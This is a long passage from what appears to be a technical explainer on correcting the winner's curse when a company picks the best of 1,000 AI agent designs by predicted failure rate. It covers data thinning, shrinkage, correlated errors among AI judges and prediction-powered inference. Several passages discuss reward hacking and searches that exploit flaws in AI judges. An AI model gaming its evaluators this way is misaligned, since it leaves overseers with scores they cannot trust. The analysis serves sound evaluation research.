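Data thinning can split even a single score. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. For each design, the company draws a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. It adds the number to the score to make one copy and subtracts it to make another. Each copy has the right average, and the errors in the two copies are independent because

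covariance = variance of the original error − variance of the added noise = 4 − 4 = 0

The company picks the winner from the first copies and estimates its failure rate from the second. But each copy is less accurate than the original score, with an error of 2.83 points instead of 2. In the running example, the winner's true rate would average 9.7% instead of 9.1%, and the interval around its estimate would extend 5.5 points either way. Changing the mix of score and noise would improve the choice but widen the interval, or the reverse.

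The copies are independent only if the errors are normal and the company knows their standard deviation. Thinning also works for several other kinds of data, including failure counts, but it can't split a single pass-or-fail result. Data fission is a related method for cases where the two pieces remain dependent. The company chooses a winner with the first piece, then analyses the second given the first. This has worked for some pass-or-fail data, but the calculations are often difficult and standard software can't do them.

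Adding noise to the scores before choosing a winner can lead to shorter intervals than widening does. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) simulated contests between 100 equally good candidates and chose each winner from the noisy scores. They compared the intervals from data fission with the narrowest intervals centred on the winner's original score that would contain the truth often enough. The fission intervals were narrower on average, even though an analyst would need to know the truth to calculate the others.

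Another option is to add randomness to the choice and then use all the data for the estimate. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) picks the winner at random, with much higher odds for better scores. The user sets how far the chosen score may fall below the best score on average, and that limit determines the amount of randomness. In the paper's example with normally distributed data, the winners were nearly as good as those chosen without randomness. The older conditional method produced intervals nearly six times as long, and splitting the data in half led to clearly worse choices. But the company has to add the randomness before it chooses, so it can't use this method to correct the score of a winner it has already picked.

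These methods offer two kinds of guarantee. A conditional guarantee holds for each design that might have won, while an average guarantee holds only for all possible winners taken together.

| Method | Guarantee | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional interval | Conditional | Normal errors of known size, and an exact selection rule |
| Simultaneous interval | Average | A full list of the possible winners |
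| Hybrid | Average | Normal errors of known size, and an exact selection rule |
| Zoom correction | Average | A bound on the errors, and a full list of the possible winners |
| Data thinning | Conditional | A known type of error, and a search that sees only one copy |
| Data fission | Conditional | As for thinning, and a special calculation |
| Randomised choice | Conditional | Randomness added before the choice |

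A company that will deploy one design should prefer a conditional guarantee. In the comparison by Bakshi and colleagues, the zoom correction's intervals were accurate enough on average, but not for the particular winners the search had picked.

### Different methods for different goals

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman and colleagues compared these and other corrections. They distinguish two errors in the winning score: its distance from the winner's own true performance and its distance from the truly best option's performance. The difference between the two errors is the regret. In the running example, the safest of the 1,000 designs has an average true rate of 7.1%. The winning score is therefore 5.2 points below the winner's true rate and 3.2 points below the safest design's, so the regret is about 2 points.

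Their main simulations had two options and 20 to 100 observations in total, with 20,000 repetitions of each setting. They measured the true difference between the options in standard deviations of the individual outcomes. Another simulation copied the pattern of results on Optimizely, a platform where companies compare versions of a web page. It had two to ten options and 5,700 visitors, and 82% of the options had no effect. For estimates of the winner's own performance, the results favour these methods:

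| Goal | No true difference | Difference of 0.2 to 0.5 | Difference of 0.8 | Web-page simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error on average | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction | Cross-fitting |
| Smallest squared error | Shrinkage or bootstrap | Shrinkage or no correction | No correction | Shrinkage |
| Reliable 95% interval | Sample splitting | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | No correction | Empirical likelihood |
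| Choosing the best option | Any choice is equally good | Best raw score | Best raw score | Best raw score |

Cross-fitting splits the data in half, chooses a winner on each half, estimates its performance on the other half, and averages the two estimates. This removes the bias, but the two halves may choose different winners, and then the average doesn't describe either design. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much winning scores tend to overshoot, then subtracts that amount from the winner's score. The standard version is unreliable when the designs are nearly tied, and the modified versions depend on settings that are hard to choose well.

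The authors' own method, empirical likelihood, measures how much reweighting the observations would need to fit each possible value of the best option. Its interval contains the values that require little reweighting. In their simulations, these intervals were reliable in more settings than those of the other methods.

No method was best for every goal, and an unbiased estimate was often not the most accurate one. In the web-page simulation, bootstrap corrections overtook shrinkage on squared error as the number of options grew. The simulation stopped at ten options, so it provides little evidence about a search among 1,000.

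*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) gives a different correction for designs that a developer tunes through continuous settings, such as the weights in an investment portfolio. The developer calculates the expected overstatement from a formula, without splitting the data, but needs a mathematical description of the objective and the tuning process.

### The Bayesian reply

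All these corrections assume that selection makes the winner's estimate unreliable. In 1994, the statistician A. P. Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian has no reason to agree. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes his conclusion that "no further adjustment for selection is required". A Bayesian estimate already takes all 1,000 scores into account, and those scores determine which design won, so learning that number 417 won adds no information.

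In the running example, the Bayesian starts from the prior belief that true failure rates are normally distributed, with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Of the variance in the scores, 36% comes from real differences. The posterior mean, which is the average true rate given the scores, is therefore

12 − 0.36 × (12 − 3.9) = 9.1%

This is exactly the average true rate of such a winner. Moving a score towards the overall mean in this way is called shrinkage. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of 6.7% to 11.4%. If these assumptions hold, testing this winner against a 5% limit would almost certainly waste the company's 3,000 trials.

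The two sides average over different things. One holds the 1,000 true rates fixed and finds that the winner's score is too low on average. The other, the Bayesian, draws true rates from the prior and considers all designs that might score 3.9%. Their true rates average 9.1%, whether or not the designs win.

Shrinkage can also improve the choice of design. Suppose one design scores 3.9% but is so unusual that the predictor's error on it has a standard deviation of 4 points. Another scores 5.0%, and its error has a standard deviation of 1 point. Their shrunken estimates are 11.0% and 7.2%, so the second design is the better choice even though its raw score is worse.

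### When shrinkage fails

A Bayesian estimate of the winner's true effect has to use all the scores. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference*, revisit an example with ten treatments in which higher scores are better and half of the variation in true effects comes from a factor all the treatments share. The winner scores 3.25. An analyst who looks only at that score would estimate a true effect of 0.65. Given that the other nine treatments scored lower, the right estimate is 0.40, because their scores suggest that the shared factor is less favourable than the winner's score alone would indicate. AI designs built on the same base model could be related in the same way, and the company should then use the whole family's scores to estimate the shared part. Lu and Deng also show that an estimate from the winner's score alone can be too low if the errors are more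 strongly related than the true effects.

A Bayesian analysis must also account for discarded results. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a case in which an analyst estimates a success rate only after seeing at least two successes. If the true rate is the same in every repetition of the experiment, this selection affects the Bayesian estimate. A company would be in a similar position if it ran a noisy predictor on one design many times and kept only the best score.

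The prior is harder to get right, because the company has to assume how much of the scores' standard deviation of 2.5 points is error. Its estimate for the winner depends on that assumption:

| Assumed standard deviation of the errors | Share of variance taken as real | Shrunken estimate for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100% | 3.9% |
| 1 point | 84% | 5.2% |
| 1.5 points | 64% | 6.8% |
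| 2 points (correct) | 36% | 9.1% |
| 2.5 points | 0% | 12.0% |

Every row fits the observed spread of the scores equally well. If the company believes that its predictor is twice as accurate as it really is, three quarters of the original overstatement remains. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores themselves, but they also require the size of the errors. With only a few candidates, the estimated prior is unreliable.

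Ordinary shrinkage can misestimate the winner's true rate even with the right standard deviation, if the errors don't follow the distribution it assumes. Suppose the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points on most designs but 6 points on one design in 100, and nobody can tell which designs those are. If the winner scores 2.5%, there is a 63% chance that it is one of the designs with the larger standard deviation. Ordinary shrinkage would estimate its true rate at 8.6%, but the correct estimate is 10.4%.

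Andrews and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They used estimates of economic mobility in American neighbourhoods to simulate a programme that picks the most promising neighbourhoods in each of 50 large areas. Empirical Bayes corrections reduced the overstatement but did not eliminate it. A normal prior removes the winner's curse if it matches the distribution of the true effects, but generally does not otherwise.

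### Open-ended searches and shared errors

Like data carving, conditional inference requires an exact selection rule. AI agents may not follow one if they invent new designs after seeing earlier scores, abandon some directions and stop when a result looks good. Even a complete log doesn't show what they would have done if the scores had been different. Simultaneous intervals don't require a selection rule, but they do require a list of every design that could have won, which an open-ended search may not have.

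Thinning suits such a search best. If the company splits each score before the agents see it, the agents can use the first copies however they like without biasing the second copies. The company can't apply thinning later to scores the agents have already seen. If related designs share errors, the added noise must follow the same pattern, so the company has to know that pattern.

None of these methods removes an error that the predictor makes on every design. If every score were two points too low, shrinkage would estimate the winner's true failure rate at 7.1% instead of 9.1%.

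## Whether a separately trained predictor can validate the choice

A second predictor costs less to run than real trials. The company could train one on other data, keep it out of the search, and use it to score only the winning design. How much a low score would support the choice depends on shared error, the tendency of both predictors to make the same mistakes on the same designs.

### How much of the winning error carries over

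Call the predictor that ranked the 1,000 designs the search predictor. Let e₁ be its error on a design and e₂ the second predictor's error on the same design. Suppose both errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The second predictor's error then has two parts:

e₂ = ρe₁ + u

Here u is the part that is unrelated to the search predictor's error. The search never used the second predictor's scores, so u did not help any design to win, and on the winner it averages zero. But the winner won partly because e₁ was favourable, so ρe₁ does not average zero. Therefore

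second predictor's average error on the winner = ρ × search predictor's average error on the winner

If all 1,000 designs are equally good, the search predictor overstates the winner's safety by an average of 3.2 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.6, the second predictor overstates it by about 1.9, although it had no part in the choice. (If its errors have a different standard deviation from the search predictor's, the inherited error grows or shrinks in proportion.)

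In the running example, the winner scores 3.9%, but its true failure rate averages 9.1%. The table shows what a second predictor would predict if its errors also had a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Correlation between the errors | Second predictor's score for the winner, on average | Chance that this score is below the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 6.0% | 28% |
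| 0.9 | 4.4% | 75% |

Nearly every score below the limit would be a false assurance, because a winner like this almost never has a true rate below 5%.

Even complete agreement between the predictors is weak evidence. Suppose the second predictor also scores the winner at 3.9%. If the two predictors' errors were independent, the company's best estimate of the true rate, using the same prior as before, would fall from 9.1% to 7.7%. With ρ = 0.6, it would fall only to 8.7%. Averaging many answers from the second predictor might shrink u, but the inherited error would remain.

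### Why separate training data are not enough

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies this problem in decisions about people, such as which patient should get which treatment. An organisation fits a model to past decisions and their outcomes, uses it to find a better decision rule, and then estimates how much the rule would improve outcomes. Because nobody has observed outcomes under the new rule, many organisations use a model to predict them, which is called model-based evaluation. The company would be doing the same if it used a second predictor to estimate a failure rate that nobody had observed.

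In the most careful version, the organisation trains one model to find the rule and another to evaluate it. It uses four separate samples, two for training the models and two for choosing and evaluating the rule. The estimate then averages

true value of the rule + average error of the evaluation model on the choices the rule makes

With separate samples, the random noise in the evaluation model averages out of the second term, but bias remains because it is the error a model makes on certain cases whichever sample it is trained on. If both models overrate the same cases, the rule will favour those cases and the evaluation model will overrate them again. If shared biases account for 60% of the variance of each predictor's errors and the rest is independent noise, ρ is 0.6, however carefully the company separates the data.

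Bastani and colleagues' first example has one adjustable setting, t, which runs from 0 to 1. The outcome improves steadily until t is close to 1, then drops to zero. The organisation fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data, with t varying at random. If the peak is at t = 0.99, the line's typical (root-mean-square) error is only about 6% of the peak value. But the line keeps rising past the peak, so the organisation chooses t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 99.5% of the peak value and the true outcome is zero. A second line fitted to other data would be identical and would confirm the prediction. The mistake barely affects average accuracy, because only 1% of the data lie beyond the peak.

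A sudden drop like this is unusual, but the example needs one only because it has a single setting. Bastani and colleagues point out that with many variables, there are many rare combinations on which a model can be wrong without losing much average accuracy. That seems at least as true of AI agents, whose designs can differ in prompts, tools, training data and much else.

A more flexible model would not necessarily solve the problem, because flexible models need regularization, a penalty that keeps them from overfitting sparse data. In the second example, an agency can send refugees to city A or city B. A refugee's outcome depends on a personal characteristic, x, and not on the city. Almost everyone in the records went to B, so the data can barely distinguish an effect of x in both cities from an effect of x in B alone. The regularized model assigns half the effect to each explanation.

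The model's predictions for B are still correct, because the two halves add up to the full effect. For A it includes only half the effect, so it predicts that people with a low x would do better there. It recommends sending them to A and predicts an average gain of 0.2 times the effect of one unit of x, but the true gain is zero. A second model trained on other records would split the effect in the same way and predict the same gain.

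In this example the model is accurate and stable, its form can represent the true relationship, and the past assignments were random. However, the proof assumes that the share of people assigned to A shrinks as the records grow. With a fixed share, enough data would correct the model. The danger is therefore greatest for rare cases, and the best-scoring design out of 1,000 may well be a rare case.

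### A simulation with no possible improvement

Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, modelled on a 2018 study that reported large employment gains from algorithmic matching. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work depended half on the person and half on the location, with no special benefit from any pairing, so when every location is full, moving people around can't change the expected employment rate. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign another 1,000, and repeated the assignment 250 times.

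The method from the 2018 study, which uses boosted decision trees, produced false gains of around 60%. Two other kinds of model produced smaller false gains. The researchers then retrained each kind of model on 250 random resamples of the training data and used the new models to evaluate the assignment. This did not reduce the false gain from penalised regression at all. It reduced the false gain from boosted trees, which stayed large, and removed most of the false gain from a type of random forest. In other versions of the simulation, the random forest estimates were also substantially wrong. Resamples overlap with the original data, so this experiment doesn't test a fully separate predictor. The evidence that a predictor trained on separate data can fail comes from the two mathematical examples.

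The simulation shows how large a false gain can be, but it doesn't show that the gains in the 2018 study were false. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), a reply by researchers from that study, uses real data. It relies on the resettlement agency having placed refugees more or less at random. It looks at the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. The result depends on observed outcomes and not on a model's predictions.

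In the original data, 33.7% of the refugees had found work. The model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points from matching, and the estimate from observed outcomes was 14.2 points. Two estimates that combined predictions with outcomes were 9.6 and 10.8 points. Bansak and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of a winner's curse, and suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations, which would offset it. So shared bias does not always favour the winner. But checking this required real outcomes, and even with them the 95% interval around the 14.2 points runs from −0.4 to 28.8, which is consistent with the model having overstated the gain by a lot or not at all.

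Most researchers don't use a second model. Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* for papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, used it to improve a decision and reported the improvement in the abstract. They found 55, of which 53 relied on model-based evaluation. In 35 of those, the same fitted model both chose the decision and evaluated it. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The most common defence, made in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately, but the straight line also predicted accurately.

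### Why agreement cannot reveal shared error

A company with several predictors might try to detect shared error by comparing their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this can't work without outside information. They study AI judges, models that score other models' answers, and treat each score as the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If an answer were better than we thought by some amount h, and every judge's error on it were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same, so no calculation on the scores can tell the two situations apart.

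For example, five predictors might all estimate a design's failure rate at 2%, whether the true rate is 2% or 9%. Disagreement between predictors reveals only the errors they don't share, so close agreement doesn't rule out a large shared error. Averaging reduces the unshared errors, so a panel that disagrees widely can still have a reliable average.

Averaging therefore has a limited effect on the winner's curse. If J predictors have errors with standard deviation σ and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

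v = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.6, averaging four predictors reduces the variance to 0.70σ², and adding more can't reduce it below 0.60σ². If the company ranked 1,000 equally good designs by the average score, the overstatement would fall from 3.2σ with one predictor to 2.7σ with four and 2.5σ with an unlimited number.

Afrin and Shihab also give a bound for a search that picks the best of K candidates by average score. Apart from any constant error that affects all the candidates equally, the expected overstatement is at most

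√(2v ln K)

For this bound, v must also limit how often very large errors occur. With a single predictor and 1,000 candidates, the bound is 3.7σ, compared with the 3.2σ expected for independent normal errors. On average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound. The bound holds even when the candidates' errors are related. It also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors on each new candidate still average zero given all the information available to the search. A search that keeps exploiting a flaw in the judges breaks this condition.

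To use the bound, the company has to know v, which requires an outside measure of quality. One imperfect measure is not enough, because its noise looks like an error that all the judges share. If the measure rates one design 3 points too low, every judge appears to have rated that design 3 points too high. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two outside measures whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. For each candidate, they subtract each measure from the judges' average score. Because these errors are unrelated, the covariance between the two differences equals v.

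This requires a great deal of data. Afrin and Shihab tried a version with a guaranteed margin of error on school mathematics problems, using the known answers as one measure and a separate AI judge as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the variance estimate was typically 0.017, but the allowance for uncertainty was about 0.61, so the guarantee was useless. They calculate that making the allowance as small as the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. Using two AI judges as the outside measures may not work either. Two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

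Averaging still helps somewhat. When Afrin and Shihab used five judges instead of one to choose among 32 answers, the chosen answer was correct 2.8 percentage points more often and the overstatement fell. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average at picking correct answers.

### How independent AI judges are in practice

Researchers often summarise shared error as an effective number of judges:

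effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as that of the actual judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it for nine leading models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses.

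| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choosing the better response | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

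All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

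Adding more judges barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on right-or-wrong judgements, and to between 2.3 and 3.8 when the goal was to reproduce how people's answers were divided. For the second goal, they estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most 4.0 votes.

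Using judges from different companies does not reliably reduce the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Differences in capability mattered more, and the correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were much less accurate, and the mixed panel of eleven was right less often than the three frontier models from different providers (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate.

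These correlations describe mistakes on single items, but the company needs the correlation between errors in the estimated failure rates of whole designs. That correlation could well be higher, because averaging over many items tends to cancel one-off errors but not those that come from consistently overlooking a certain kind of failure. The ρ of 0.6 used above is therefore not obviously pessimistic.

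### Detecting shared error

Shared error can sometimes be detected without knowing which answers are correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The rate at which this happens is therefore a lower bound on the rate of false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim. This is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof, because the test adds a fact that the scores lack, that exactly one claim in each pair is true.

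The test misses models that consistently give the wrong answer. If both models accept "61 is larger than 72" and reject the reverse, neither contradicts itself. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, checking for contradictions caught 30% to 78% of the false agreements in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, the range was 5% to 77%. The company could ask its predictors whether design A fails more often than design B, and then whether B fails more often than A. If both predictors gave the same contradictory answers, the company would have good reason to distrust them, but finding no shared contradictions would be only weak evidence that they are right.

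The same study explains why less correlated errors may not help much. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.2%. In experiments with 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by about that much for one type of probe, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, pairing across families reduced the correlation but not false agreement.

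Gorbett and colleagues also trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data. This lowered the correlation by only 0.04 for one type of probe and not at all for the other. Reading internal activity instead of written answers reduced false agreement, but only because the probes were more accurate; their errors were at least as strongly correlated.

On familiar material, a trained detector given one false agreement and one correct one ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time. On datasets it had not seen, that fell to about 65%, compared with 50% for chance, and for some pairs of models it did worse than chance. A search for new agent designs is likely to produce unfamiliar cases too.

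### What a second predictor would have to provide

For the second predictor's score to count as strong evidence about the winner, it would have to meet three conditions.

To validate the choice, a separately trained predictor must use different methods as well as different data. Training Scientist AI a second time on other data, for example, would leave any bias from the training method in place. It might be better to pair a predictor that runs designs in a simulator with one that reads their code and training records. Even then, both could miss the same problems, for instance if the same people had decided what counts as a failure.

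The company must also measure both predictors' errors against real outcomes on designs similar to the winner, preferably earlier winners and near-winners. Testing on ordinary designs is not enough, because a predictor can be accurate on almost all of them and still be wrong about the design it recommends, as the straight line was in Bastani and colleagues' example.

That measurement takes many trials. Suppose the company runs 150 trials on each of 20 such designs, which uses all 3,000. With true rates around 9%, each measured rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, more than the 2-point errors the company wants to study. It could split each design's trials in half and treat the halves as Afrin and Shihab's two outside measures, since their chance errors are independent, but 20 designs are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the company knew all 20 true rates exactly, an estimated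 correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the second predictor's inherited error could be anywhere from 1 to 4 points. Running the same 3,000 trials on the winner would measure its failure rate to within about one point, so measuring the second predictor is worthwhile only if the company will use it for many searches.

Finally, the second predictor must have no role in the search. For instance, if engineers revise the winner until the second predictor gives it a passing score, that score becomes selection evidence too.

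A second predictor that met all three conditions could support a prior belief about the winner and so reduce the number of real trials needed. Its score would still be a prediction, so it would not be enough to certify the winner.

### Rejecting designs and directing trials

A second predictor is more useful for rejecting designs than for approving them. Because it shares some errors with the first, it scores the winner too favourably on average, so a bad score is a serious warning. Rejecting a design for a bad score could at worst lose the company a good design, but it can't raise the final test's false-pass rate as long as nobody has used the real trials.

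The benefit can be large if the search predictor has a flaw that the second predictor does not share. In the earlier example, one design in 1,000 was unsafe but got a near-perfect score because of such a flaw, and only 33% of the winners from searches of 1,000 designs were safe. If a second predictor detected four out of five of these designs and the company removed them, about 74% of the winners would be safe. If both predictors had the flaw, the figure would stay at 33%.

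The benefit is smaller for ordinary errors. If the company ranked the 1,000 designs by the average of the two predictors' scores, the winner's true failure rate would average 8.9% with ρ = 0.6 and 8.5% with independent errors, compared with 9.1% for the search predictor alone. In either role, the second predictor becomes part of the search, so its favorable score for the winner is no longer separate evidence.

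The second predictor can also help the company decide where to run exploratory trials. When two predictors give very different failure rates for a design or a type of task, at least one is wrong, and a few trials may show which. Cases on which they agree with little confidence are also worth checking. When Gorbett and colleagues checked the 10% of agreed claims on which the probes were least confident, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% in a random check.

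The company should still choose some exploratory trials at random, because the predictors won't disagree when they confidently make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study of language-model judges in which labelling the examples with the most disagreement was no better than labelling random ones. The final test still needs tasks in the proportions expected in use, regardless of the predictors' results on them.

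## Combining a predictor with a small number of real outcomes

A predictor that can't certify the chosen design can still reduce the number of real trials the company needs to measure that design's failure rate. The company applies the predictor to many cases, uses the real trials to measure the predictor's error on this design, and corrects for it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name. For simple averages, it is the same as the "difference estimator", which survey statisticians already used.

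The method needs a prediction for each case, not one score for the whole design. Suppose running the winner is cheap and the main expense of a real trial is careful human review of each run. The predictor can then be an AI judge that uses the record of a run to classify whether the winner failed. The company has 3,000 labelled cases, which are runs with a real outcome. It also runs the winner on 100,000 more tasks from the same source. These are the unlabelled cases, which only the AI judge assesses.

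### The estimate, step by step

Write y for the real outcome of a case (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and f for the prediction.

1. Average f over the N unlabelled cases.
2. On each of the n labelled cases, subtract the prediction from the outcome, and average the differences.
3. Add the two averages.

Suppose the winner's true failure rate is 9.1%, and the judge catches 70% of its failures and wrongly flags 1% of its successes. The judge then flags about 7.3% of the 100,000 unlabelled cases. The 3,000 labelled cases contain 291 failures, slightly more than the expected 273, and the judge flags 231 of the 3,000. The actual failure rate in the labelled cases therefore exceeds the judge's rate by (291 − 231)/3,000, or 2.0 points, so the combined estimate is 7.3 + 2.0 = 9.3%. The labelled cases alone would have given 9.7%. The combined estimate is closer to the truth because the judge flagged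 7.7% of the labelled cases but only 7.3% of the unlabelled ones, a sign that the labelled cases included more failures than usual.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the predictor is. If the predictions average F over all such cases and the true failure rate is θ, the first average has an expected value of F and the second has an expected value of θ − F, so their sum has an expected value of θ. The company can therefore use the same predictor that picked the winner, even though the search exploited its errors. If the predictor gave every case the winner's inflated score of 3.9%, the estimate would be 3.9% plus the observed failure rate minus 3.9%, which is just the failure rate observed in the real trials.

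### How many real trials a predictor is worth

The two averages come from separate cases, so their variances add:

variance of the estimate = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

With 100,000 unlabelled cases, the first term is tiny. The second is small if the predictions are usually right, because y − f is then usually zero. In the example, Var(y − f) is 0.036. The accuracy of an estimate from the real trials alone depends on Var(y), which is 0.083. Using the predictions shrinks the 95% interval from ±1.0 to ±0.7 points, as if the company had run about 6,500 real trials instead of 3,000.

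A poor predictor can make this basic version worse than the real trials alone. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that when labelled cases are a small share of the total, this happens if Var(f) is more than twice the covariance of y and f. A judge that flagged runs at random would only add noise. The remedy is to give the predictions a weight, λ:

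estimate = average y + λ × (average f, unlabelled − average f, labelled)

With λ = 1 this is the basic version, and with λ = 0 it uses only the real trials. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. The variance is lowest when

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

which is 0.82 in the example. With very many unlabelled cases, this weight reduces the variance from Var(y)/n to Var(y)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The real trials are then worth 1/(1 − r²) times their number.

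| Correlation, r | Multiplier | What 3,000 real trials are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 8,300 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 15,800 |

In practice the company has to estimate the best weight, which reduces the benefit only slightly with thousands of labelled cases but can cancel it with a few dozen.

The gain matters most for close decisions. With a 5% limit and 3,000 real trials, a design that fails 4.5% of the time passes about 35% of the time, and adding the judge's predictions would raise that to nearly 60%. The same method works for comparing two agents on the same tasks, but Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain that the gain then depends on the correlation between the predicted and actual differences. If that correlation is 0.5, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 1,160 tasks instead of 1,550.

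Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test a limit in another way. They use the labelled cases to estimate how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms, then convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports. With the judge above, a 5% limit becomes 1% + 0.69 × 5%, or 4.45%. They then make the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty in the judge's two error rates. The company learns what kind of mistakes its judge makes, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less powerful than the prediction-powered ones. In the example, it would hardly improve on the real trials alone, because it doesn't use the winner's failure rate in the labelled cases. The standard error at the limit would be 0.39 points, compared with 0.40 for the trials alone and 0.28 for the weighted estimate.

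### Why rare failures usually gain less

Judges that seem accurate can correlate poorly with rare failures. If a design fails at rate p, and the judge catches a share s of the failures and flags a share g of all cases, then

r² = p(s − g)² / ((1 − p) × g(1 − g))

The table gives the resulting multipliers for two judges.

| True failure rate | Judge catches 70%, 1% false alarms | Judge catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms |
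|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 1.005 | 1.1 |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, 100,000 runs contain about 100 failures. The first judge flags 70 of them along with about 1,000 successes, so its flags are a poor guide to which runs failed.

Very strict limits pose a further problem, because the winner may fail in ways the predictor never flags, and only real outcomes can show how often. To rule out a 0.1% rate of such failures, the company needs the same 2,995 failure-free trials as under the zero-failure rule, unless it is willing to trust the predictor. The interval above is also unsafe for these limits because, like the t-test in the simple Seldonian algorithm, it shows almost no uncertainty when the labelled cases contain no failures and no flags. The company should use the exact binomial rule for rare failures and keep the prediction-powered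 estimate for failure rates of a few percent or more.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts is wrong at least as often as the evaluated model fails, and is right at least half the time, then r² is at most 0.5. They also prove that with randomly drawn labels, no unbiased method can exceed the multiplier 1/(1 − r²). Such a judge can therefore at most double the value of the real trials, however many unlabelled cases the company adds.

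The reason is easiest to see when failures are rare. Suppose the design fails in 10 of 1,000 runs and the judge mislabels at least 10 runs. If the judge flags 8 of the failures, it misses 2, so it must also flag at least 8 successful runs. At least half of its flags are then false, so r² can't exceed 0.5.

The limit still applies when a judge has high agreement with human reviewers. If a design fails 1% of the time, a judge that approves every run agrees with the reviewers 99% of the time but provides no information. The safer the design, the fewer mistakes the judge can make before the limit applies. For a design that fails once in 1,000 runs, the judge would have to be wrong less than once in 1,000.

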